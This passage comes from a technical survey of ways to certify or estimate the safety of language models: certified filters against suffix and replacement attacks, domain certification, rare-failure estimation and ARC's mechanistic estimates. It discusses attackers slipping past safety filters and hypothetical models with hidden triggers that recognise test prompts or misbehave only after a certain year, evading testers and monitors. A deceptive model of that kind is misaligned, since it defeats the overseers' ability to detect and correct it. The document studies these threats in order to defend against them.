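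If the filter classifies a request as harmful and an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end to hide it, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure must reject the prompt. Twenty-one checks cover all 10^94 possible endings because the procedure removes the added tokens, whatever they are.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. These figures are for a prompt of 100 tokens, including the additions:

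| Permitted additions | Growth of the number of checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | m | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | n·m | 1,811 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | (n·m)² | over a million |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | n^m | about 7 × 10^20 |

So the guarantee takes little computation when the attack leaves the harmful request in one piece, but the computation again grows exponentially when the added tokens can go anywhere.

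With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of the harmful prompts in a standard test set, which is the filter's accuracy on those prompts without any attack. A smaller classifier trained for the purpose reached 100%. The procedure may also reject harmless prompts because a shortened version looks harmful, as "How do I kill a frozen program?" might after losing its last words. With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly.

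The certificate covers only the filter, not the language model behind it. It also doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even when nothing has been added to them, or attacks that reword a request instead of adding to it.

Randomized smoothing covers replacements. It makes many noisy copies of a prompt, runs a safety detector on each, and uses the average verdict. In a simple version, the noise hides each token independently with probability β. If an attacker replaces m tokens, the noise hides all of them in a fraction β^m of the copies, and those copies look just as they would have without the attack. The attack can therefore change the average verdict by at most

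1 − β^m.

With β = 0.9 and m = 6, the change is at most 0.47. A detector that flagged every noisy copy of the original request would still flag more than half the copies after six replacements. But it would have to recognise a 20-token request from about two visible tokens. Less noise makes detection easier but weakens the guarantee.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculate a tighter bound for several kinds of noise. They assume the worst case, that the detector succeeds on exactly the noisy copies the attack makes rarest. For a safety detector based on GPT-4o, with noise that replaces tokens at random, the certificate covers 2.02 changed tokens on average. When the attacker controls only text at the end of the prompt, the certificate for a detector based on Llama 3 8B covers 6.41.

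These numbers are small, but Chen and colleagues point out that a certificate should not cover additions of unlimited length. A long enough addition can change what a request means, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would still reject that prompt because it contains the harmful request. The number of tokens added is a poor measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing, so a method can meet its guarantee about added tokens and still misclassify the request.

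Some certificates achieve more by assuming something about the attacker. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt. The guarantee covers attacks that add an ending to the prompt, provided the ending usually stops working once SmoothLLM has changed at least a certain number of its characters. Known attacks may well meet this condition, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds an ending that tolerates more changes.

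The neighbourhood can also be defined inside the network, where each text becomes a list of numbers and a verifier can pass ranges of numbers through the layers. Marco Casadio and others have studied certificates of this kind for language. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three safety classifiers, the largest based on Llama 3.1 8B, and drew boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts. They then checked whether the classifier labels every point in the box harmful. The classifiers did well in ordinary tests, but in every box they tried, the verifier found a point that the classifier labels safe. Such a point need not correspond to any text a user could type, so some of these gaps may be impossible to exploit.

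### Every prompt, by comparison with a small model

One method does cover every prompt, of any length, without examining any of them. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to answer only medical questions, even when a user tries to trick it into answering others. Their algorithm, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on medical text. The guide takes a proposed answer as input, without the user's prompt, and computes how probable that answer would be as medical text.

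Write L(y | x) for the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) for the guide's probability of y. For an answer of N tokens, VALID works as follows:

1. The main model proposes an answer y.
2. VALID releases it if L(y | x) ≤ r^N · G(y), where r is a chosen limit on the ratio per token.
3. Otherwise, the main model proposes another answer. After T failed attempts, the system declines to reply.

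The bound follows in two steps. If y fails the test in step 2, the system never releases it, and its probability is 0. If y passes, the main model proposes it with probability L(y | x) on each attempt, which is at most r^N · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so in both cases

probability of releasing y, given x ≤ T · r^N · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the main model very likely to give a particular off-topic answer, but that high probability also makes the answer fail the test. The proof does not depend on the main model's weights, so it would hold for a model of any size.

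For example, let r = 32 and T = 1, and take answers of 20 tokens. If the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic answer a geometric mean probability of 1 in 1,000, no prompt can make the system release that answer with a probability above (32/1,000)^20, or about 10^-30. If the guide gives the tokens of a medical answer a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20, the answer always passes, because the main model's probability cannot exceed 1 and 32/20 is greater than 1.

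In the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 8B, and the guide had 184 million weights. When Emde and colleagues set the threshold so that the system wrongly refused 10% of on-topic answers, the bound was below 10^-10 for 95% of the off-topic test answers. To get a bound of 10^-5 for all of those test answers, they had to let the system wrongly refuse 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without the certificate to 66.7% with a bound of 10^-5 and 47.7% with a bound of 10^-10. That is a large drop for a medical service, although more attempts per question would recover some of the refused answers.

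The bound is also weaker than it looks because it applies to each exact answer separately. Suppose an off-topic answer has 17 places where either of two words would do, which gives 131,072 versions. The system could always produce one of these versions, each with a probability of 7.6 × 10^-6, and still satisfy a certificate of 10^-5.

Summing the bounds over all off-topic answers would close this gap. For answers of N tokens, the sum is T · r^N times the guide's probability of writing an off-topic answer of that length. In the example with r = 32 and N = 20, the sum is useful only if the guide writes off-topic answers of that length less than once in 10^30 attempts, which no practical number of samples could show. Emde and colleagues accept that the sum is intractable and use the worst answer in a finite test set instead. The theorem holds exactly for any specific answer, but the claim about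 off-topic answers in general depends on the test set being representative.

A chatbot that handles ten requests a second receives about 300 million a year, so Emde and colleagues propose a bound of about 10^-9 for a company that can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. This calculation works for one particular reply. If there were a million possible off-topic replies, the bound on each would have to be a million times smaller.

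VALID can express only properties that can be judged from the answer alone. It works well for topic and style, since a model trained only on medical text assigns low probability to every part of a plan for tax fraud. But "once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing taxes and a bad one to a question about showering, and the guide scores it the same way in both cases because the question isn't part of its input. A small guide may also give similar probabilities to a correct medical instruction and its opposite. Emde and colleagues say the method can probably silence a model but not align it.

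The method also needs a narrow domain. A guide for a general assistant would have to assign reasonably high probability to almost every kind of text, including text that is harmful only in some contexts, so the bound would exclude very little.

### A simpler machine in place of the transformer

A verifier could also work on a simpler stand-in for the transformer, such as the weighted automata that Agarwal and colleagues extract from one-layer transformers. Each automaton processes text one token at a time and updates a short list of numbers by fixed linear rules, so existing tools can analyze all the texts that fit a given pattern at once.

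The first step is to rewrite attention's weighted average as a running calculation. A machine can do this from left to right by storing the total weight so far, S, and the average so far, A. For each new token, with weight w and value u, it replaces A with

(S·A + w·u) / (S + w)

and S with S + w. (The published version divides by the total weight once too often, which is easy to correct.)

However, the weights depend on the last token of the text, which a machine reading from the left has not reached yet. Agarwal and colleagues build the calculation for one fixed last token. In their one-layer model, the machine could store a separate S and A for every token in the vocabulary. In a deeper transformer, this would not be enough, because the weights in later layers depend on the whole text.

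The second step uses the table of model outputs to turn the running calculation into an automaton. Each row of the table corresponds to the beginning of a text, and each column to an ending. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a combination of the same r patterns, an automaton with r numbers in its list can reproduce the table exactly. If the rank is higher than r, the method keeps only the r largest patterns, which introduces an error.

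Even very simple attention needs this approximation. Suppose a transformer pays equal attention to every token and outputs the share of tokens that are B. For texts that consist of one B followed by As, the output is 1 divided by the length, and the table begins:

| Beginning | Nothing added | A added | AA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| BA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BAA | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

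This is the Hilbert matrix, whose rank grows with its size, so no finite automaton reproduces the function for all lengths. But the approximation is very good. The three patterns in this small table have sizes of about 1.41, 0.12 and 0.003, and dropping the smallest changes no entry by more than 0.003.

A proof about the automaton carries over to the transformer only after allowing for two errors. When the transformer defines a probability distribution over texts, Agarwal and colleagues bound the total difference between the two machines by

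γ + 2δ,

where γ is the total error on texts up to the length used to build the table, and δ is the probability of longer texts. If this comes to 1%, texts that the automaton never produces could still have a combined probability of up to 1% in the transformer, which leaves ample room for a planted trigger.

Because the table grows exponentially, Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real transformer. They suggest shrinking the table by using random samples of it or known patterns in attention, but leave open whether any such shortcut can keep the approximation accurate.

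## Estimates of how often a model fails over a distribution of prompts

Random sampling avoids the exponential growth that makes testing every prompt impractical, because the number of runs needed does not depend on how many prompts are possible. However, the guarantee covers only how often the model fails over the distribution sampled, and it holds only with a stated level of confidence.

### What a clean sample establishes

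Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts drawn from some distribution. The probability that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that makes this probability less than 5%. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is

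p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure among the n draws raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The formula doesn't include vocabulary size or context length, so 3,000 draws without a failure give the same bound for the smallest GPT-2 as for Kimi K3, although each draw takes more compute with the larger model. The table assumes that a prompt and its reply together take 1,000 tokens, and that people send the model a billion prompts a day.

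| Certified failure rate | Clean draws needed | Operations, Kimi K3 | Failures the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 × 10^17 | 1 million a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 × 10^20 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 1 a day |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 6 × 10^26 | 1 every 2.7 years |

A large developer could test for a failure rate of one in a billion using about 1/800 of the computation of the largest known training run. Testing for a rate of one in a trillion would take more computation than that entire run.

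Estimating the failure rate also requires judging every reply. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a million would flag about 3,000 of the 3 billion, and people would have to read those. If the classifier always misses a certain kind of failure, sampling more replies won't reveal it.

People already query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At one billion prompts a day, a certified failure rate of one in a million would allow 365,000 failures a year. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a working recipe for a pathogen. If a failure must almost certainly never happen, a developer might want the expected number per year to be at most 0.01. By the rule of three, certifying this takes 300 times as many failure-free draws as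 the model will receive prompts in that year.

### Estimating what sampling cannot see

Importance sampling gets more information from each run by drawing more often from prompts that seem likely to cause failures and then correcting for the bias. Suppose ten of a million equally likely prompts cause a failure, and all ten belong to a suspicious group of 1,000. In 10,000 ordinary draws, a tester would expect 0.1 failures. If half the draws came from the suspicious group, the tester would expect about 50. Each suspicious prompt is then about 500 times as likely to be drawn, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimated failure rate is 50/500 divided by 10,000, or one in 100,000, which is the true rate. But if the ten bad prompts lie outside the group, the tester will probably see no failures and estimate the rate as zero.

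Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods of this kind on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They built eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, Spanish words, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. For each distribution they picked 256 tokens that the model rarely ranks first, on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts, and counted each token's appearance as a failure. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

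Two of the methods used importance sampling and found prompts likely to make the model fail by using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. One method adjusted the probability of each token separately. The other took a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that cause a failure only in combination.

A third method recorded the list of numbers inside the network just before the output, instead of searching for prompts. It split each list into two parts and combined the first part from one run with the second part from another, assuming that the two parts vary independently. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and a sorting trick makes it possible to count the failures among them without checking each one. A fourth method fitted a bell curve.

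Both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that do not search for a failing prompt, because sometimes nobody can find one. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2^-256 for the probability of that output.

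The ranking depends partly on how wrong estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates on the same test. The importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no prompt that produced those tokens. For safety, this is the worst kind of error, because it could lead people to believe that a failure can't happen when it can.

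Parulekar and Liu also added a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, then one case in a billion passes nine thresholds. At each threshold, the method discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It works on the network's internal numbers instead of text, and it draws them from a fitted distribution that may not match what real prompts produce.

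When overestimates and underestimates carried about the same penalty, the new method did better than recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor might prefer a method that overestimates. But neither method provides a bound, and an auditor who did not know the true probability could not tell how far off a particular estimate was.

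### From a test set to a deployment

The failures that developers worry about are very different from single-token outputs on random prompts. Angell and colleagues studied complete replies to 313 harmful requests, such as asking for help with a phishing email, with no tricks to get around the model's safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

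Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with fewer samples by altering each model's internal numbers to make harmful replies more common, sampling from the altered model, and correcting for the difference. Their method needed between a tenth and a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Unlike BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt, these estimates can be wrong, but they cover replies of ordinary length. Innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to another.

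Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the differences between prompts to predict failures that a test set is too small to contain. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In a larger set of prompts, the worst one will usually have a higher elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

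−log Q(n) ≈ A · n^(−b),

where A and b are constants fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test set.

Suppose one prompt in 10 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8, one in 100 has one above 10^-4, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-2. The exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts might see no failures, but if the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 32%.

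The main test covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst prompt among up to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

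These forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but a factor of ten is a large error in a safety claim, and more than a quarter of the forecasts were further off than that. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets. They also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they left adaptive attackers to future work.

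### From proof to mechanistic estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. This combination is very demanding because, as the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues show, a proof must allow for the worst case in everything it does not explain.

ARC now aims to produce mechanistic estimates, deduced from a network's weights without running it on sampled inputs. These estimates treat the unexplained parts of a network as random unless there is a known reason not to. For example, proving how many inputs to SHA-256 lead to a given output would require ruling out every hidden pattern in the function, whereas an estimate can assume there is no pattern until someone finds one. The result is not certain, but researchers can get a useful number from a partial explanation.

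The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough until it chose random sampling, according to its 2025 post *Competing with sampling*. The explanations behind the estimates need not make sense to people. ARC expects them to be about as large as the network and written in a formal language that an algorithm reads.

These estimates are intended for a training scheme with a model M, a distribution D over its inputs, and a detector C that outputs 1 if a reply is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer adjusts D to make catastrophes more likely and M to make them less likely. Both steps require the average of C(M(x)) over D, which is impractically slow to estimate by sampling when it is tiny.

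Suppose someone discovers from the weights that the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is (10^-6)³ = 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one. ARC calculates that estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

Three million draws is a bare minimum, since a million draws have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million draws for each condition, the estimate would usually be within about 20% of the true value, and the saving would still be enormous.

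The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the three conditions are independent. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The same 100 million draws would reveal this, because the three conditions would appear together about 100 times. But if a weaker dependence makes the true probability 10^-12, the estimate is too low by a factor of a million and the draws would almost certainly not show it. Trusting the estimate therefore requires evidence from the weights that the conditions are independent.

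### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a mechanistic estimate never has to be worse than sampling. Let M be a function with weights θ that takes two inputs, c and x. For a given c, the task is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over random x. The matching sampling principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π of at most about the same size as the weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

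1. G takes at most about 1/ε² times as long as running M once.
2. On average over random c, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of M(c, x) over x.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, a tester has time for about 10,000 runs, and their average has an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. The extra input c prevents a trivial solution in which the explanation simply contains the answer. That would work if there were only one average to estimate, but the explanation can't contain a separate answer for every c.

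ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the known structure of a function suggests an average output of 0, and someone runs the function on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should change the estimate only for those 100 inputs, which makes the average 100/2^n, until there is a reason to think that the other inputs also give 1.

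The argument for the principle is that any departure from a simple estimate must have a cause, which an explanation can identify. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are also both 1, where each x is an independent fair coin flip. Both variables in a pair are 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8 because the pairs share x₂. An explanation that identifies the shared variable lets the estimator correct the mistake without running the circuit.

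Sometimes a circuit's output differs from an even split only by chance. A circuit with 100 input bits might depend only on the first ten and happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would identify those ten bits, and the estimator would then run the circuit once for each combination. That takes about a tenth of the roughly 10,000 random runs needed to distinguish 49% from 50%.

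An estimator that only matched sampling would not help with rare catastrophes. For an event with a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the second condition allows a typical error of ε√p. That error is smaller than p only if 1/ε² is greater than 1/p, which for a one-in-a-billion event means taking as much time as more than a billion runs. ARC accepts that in some cases an estimator can do little better than sampling. It hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure, but the principle does not imply this.

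An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. A second version of the principle therefore proposes an algorithm that builds the explanation as the network trains, in about the same time as the training takes. ARC would consider doubling the total time a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true, and its accuracy is averaged over the random choices made in training. The guarantee would therefore apply to the training procedure as a whole, and a particular network could still be an exception.

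### Results on simple networks

ARC began with the geometric problem of estimating the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k given random directions. Each given direction alone excludes half of the possibilities. If 20 directions were all at right angles to one another, the probability would be exactly 2^-20, or about one in a million, but random directions are slightly correlated. ARC's method adds one direction at a time and approximates the result by a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. The method is competitive with sampling when the given directions are random, but the problem remains unsolved when a learning algorithm has chosen them.

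The most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a simple function to each number. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow a bell curve. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on rare outputs.)

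Cumulant propagation calculates summary statistics, called cumulants, for each layer from those of the layer before. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

A tiny network shows how this works. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, normally distributed inputs with average 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Subtracting the second from the first gives u, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If u followed a bell curve, its average after another ReLU would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so this estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because u is exactly 0 a quarter of the time and so does not follow a bell curve. Higher cumulants would correct some of this error. In a wide network, each number is a sum of many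 small contributions, which brings it much closer to a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the number of layers is fixed and the error tolerance is strict enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, but they also ran the method on ReLU networks of width 256. It was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

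ARC also tested the method on rare events in random networks, by estimating how often an output exceeds a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, which would usually miss any event much rarer than one in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, its typical error was less than 30%, and it continued to beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. I find this the most encouraging result in ARC's programme, because the estimates stay accurate well below the probabilities that sampling can detect. But the networks were untrained, so they had none of the learned structure that makes a language model useful or dangerous.

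The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest for better methods for deep networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets the initial problem at eight hidden layers and a width of 256, where existing methods struggle. Contestants may use any technique, but ARC strongly expects the best ones to avoid sampling. An entry from July 2026 scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on 50 networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes the entry's method, which uses the same fixed set of evenly spaced inputs for every network and a faster way to multiply matrices. The gain therefore came from a better choice of inputs, not from deducing anything from a particular network's weights.

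Trained networks are harder still. ARC's first attempt uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first table of weights is random, and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation may fail here, because training can put the important information into high-order cumulants that the method leaves out. ARC plans to approximate the network by a polynomial and learn the coefficients during training. These coefficients serve as the explanation, and the estimator must add up an infinite series built from them. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, it can do this by brute force. Otherwise it needs a more efficient method, which ARC had only partly worked out by the end of 2025. Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as an open problem.

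Paul Christiano, a senior author of the paper on random networks, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He thinks trained networks very likely have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

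### When the prompts come from somewhere else

Even a perfect estimate applies only to its own distribution. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts from D. If real users send prompts from a different distribution, and no prompt is more than r times as likely there as under D, the failure rate is at most

r · p.

If what people ask about changes modestly, r might be 2 or 10, and a low p still provides good protection. But if an attacker always sends the same prompt, r is 1 divided by the probability of that prompt under D. If D gives the prompt a probability of 10^-40, only a p below 10^-40 would rule out a failure on it.

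The three billion clean draws needed to support a failure rate below one in a billion are therefore almost irrelevant to an attacker. The estimate of 10^-18 is too, because it is far above the 10^-47 chance of hitting a hidden ten-token trigger at random. If all full-length prompts are equally likely, ruling out failure on every one would require a proved bound below 10^-4814, which would itself be a universal guarantee.

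A model can also make a test unrepresentative if it can recognise test prompts, because it could then behave well on all of them and badly elsewhere. The rule of three would still give a correct bound for the test distribution. The Alignment Research Center gives as one reason for its contest that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations staged to tempt it into misbehaving. A developer could instead watch for misbehaviour after release, but this may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

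Drawing the test prompts from real conversations would make a test harder to recognise, but it would not expose a model that waits for something new before misbehaving. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that checks each prompt for signs of the current year and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. No conversation from 2026 would make it misbehave. A tester could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies in them.

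ARC replies that the tester can choose the distribution with such a model in mind. The tester does not know who will be president in 2032, so they randomise the name and every other detail that might give the forgery away. If there are six such details with 1,000 options each, a random article gets all six right with probability 10^-18, which is too small for sampling to find in practice. A good mechanistic estimator might use the weights to identify that several separate checks feed into one harmful behaviour, and calculate the small probability that all of them succeed. Training could then reduce that probability, even if nobody had written a convincing article. The tester only has to choose a distribution that includes the trigger, which is much easier than finding the trigger.

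The distribution could be one that nobody knows how to sample from. ARC's example is a model that misbehaves when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A tester can describe the set of such prompts without being able to write one, and a mechanistic estimator might still be able to use the description to estimate how often the model fails on them.

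People in Hilton's audience asked how anyone would choose a distribution that includes a trigger nobody has imagined. Hilton answered that every form of adversarial training has to come up with plausible situations, but was not sure that this fully met the objection. I don't think it does, because the proposal replaces the search for a bad prompt with a search for a distribution that contains one. Automating that search does not remove the difficulty. The failure rate over D is an average of zeros and ones, so it is highest when D puts all its weight on a single failing prompt. Searching over all distributions therefore amounts to the original search for a failing prompt, while searching over only some of them leaves any trigger outside those distributions untested.

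A very wide distribution contains so much strange text that a harmless model might occasionally produce something the detector calls a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton therefore recommend defining catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident. The detector must also recognise a real catastrophe when a capable model's output disguises it. ARC hopes to flag replies that pass the detector for an unusual reason, but that too depends on a mechanistic explanation of the model's normal behaviour.

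Training against an estimate adds another risk. Under the matching sampling principle, estimates are accurate on average, but training selects weights that make the estimate low. Those weights could make the catastrophe rare, or they could be weights for which the estimator is wrong. ARC responds that the explaining algorithm monitors training and can identify what training selected for. Nobody has yet shown this for a deep network, and Wu and colleagues list networks with adversarially chosen weights among their unsolved problems.

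## How proof length and error grow with the size of the network

Unlike an estimate, a proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts of a network could do, and the effect of this caution depends on the size of the network. A proof about a large network might need too many operations to carry out, or it might be short enough but give a bound so weak that it establishes almost nothing. So far, weak bounds look like a harder problem than long proofs.

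### GPT-2's sizes in the formulas

Gross and colleagues' cubic proof applies to networks that output the largest of k numbers. With GPT-2's vocabulary and context length, it would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, roughly the computation needed to run the smallest GPT-2 on 530 billion tokens. The table also shows the computation needed for the sub-cubic proof, and the figures for Kimi K3's vocabulary and context length.

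| Proof | Growth of its cost | GPT-2's sizes | Kimi K3's sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | v^(k+1)·kd | more than 10^4,800 | more than 10^5,000,000 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2.7 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^22 |

The formulas leave out constant factors. On the networks that read four numbers, the cubic proof took about eight times as many operations as v³k², and the sub-cubic proof took about eleven times as many as its formula gives. At Kimi K3's sizes, the cubic proof would need at least ten times the computation of the largest known training run. The sub-cubic proof would need less than a thousandth of that computation, even with the constant factor included.

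The number of possible prompts doesn't by itself make a proof infeasible, but larger sizes also weaken the bounds. When Gross and colleagues doubled the vocabulary from 64 to 128 numbers, for sequences of ten, the accuracy established by the cubic proof fell from 91.4% to 88.2%, and that established by the sub-cubic proof fell from 67.4% to 62.2%. The networks' estimated accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. GPT-2's vocabulary is nearly ten doublings away from 64, too far to extrapolate from a single doubling.

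Depth is a more basic difficulty, because the formulas apply only to networks with one attention layer and no MLP. In such a network, what attention collects from a number depends only on that number and its position, so a table with one row per number can record it. In the second layer of a deeper network, the vector at each position already reflects the tokens before it. A complete table would need a row for every possible text up to that point, so the exponential growth would return.

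A proof could instead stay short by tabulating each token's own contribution and treating the influence of the other tokens as a remainder. But if that remainder could grow too large over several layers, the proof would establish nothing.

### Why small errors give large bounds

Even in one layer, the calculated bounds on remainders can grow quickly. The attention table in the networks of Gross and colleagues is a product of four matrices. Removing the main patterns from each matrix left four small remainders that looked like noise. In the most closely studied network, the product of these remainders shifts a comparison by at most 1.85, while one step in size adds about 7.

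The table compares that exact figure with the bounds that Gross and colleagues got from several shortcuts:

| Method | Bound on the shift | Equivalent in steps of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst once | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply a rougher measure of each one's size | 2,732 | 390 |

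With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 37 than to 50. Replacing the bound of 5.67 with the bound of 97 lowered that network's proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. A bound of 2,732 is useless because the numbers span only 63 steps.

The losses arise because the lists of numbers that one matrix stretches most are not the ones that the next matrix stretches most. The largest stretch of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any list. For the four remainders, these factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the product of the remainders can stretch a list by no more than 7.6.

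One crude bound can ruin an otherwise good proof. Gross and colleagues compared two ways of bounding the remainder for the direct path from the last number to the output, both requiring about the same amount of computation. The average proved accuracy over the 151 networks was 63.3% with the better bound and 0.0003% with the one based only on the largest stretch.

More layers make the problem worse. A transformer layer passes its input along and adds a correction. Suppose that a proof leaves an unexplained error of up to 0.01 in every layer, and that a change in a layer's input can change its correction by up to 10% as much. An error from an earlier layer can then grow by a factor of 1.1 in each later one, and the worst total after n layers is

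0.01 · (1.1^n − 1) / 0.1.

The table compares this with a growth factor of 1.5 and with two cases in which errors don't grow:

| How the errors combine | After 12 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, no growth (typical total) | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| All in the same direction, no growth | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| All in the same direction, growing by 10% per layer | 0.21 | 1,378 |
| All in the same direction, growing by 50% per layer | 2.6 | 8 × 10^15 |

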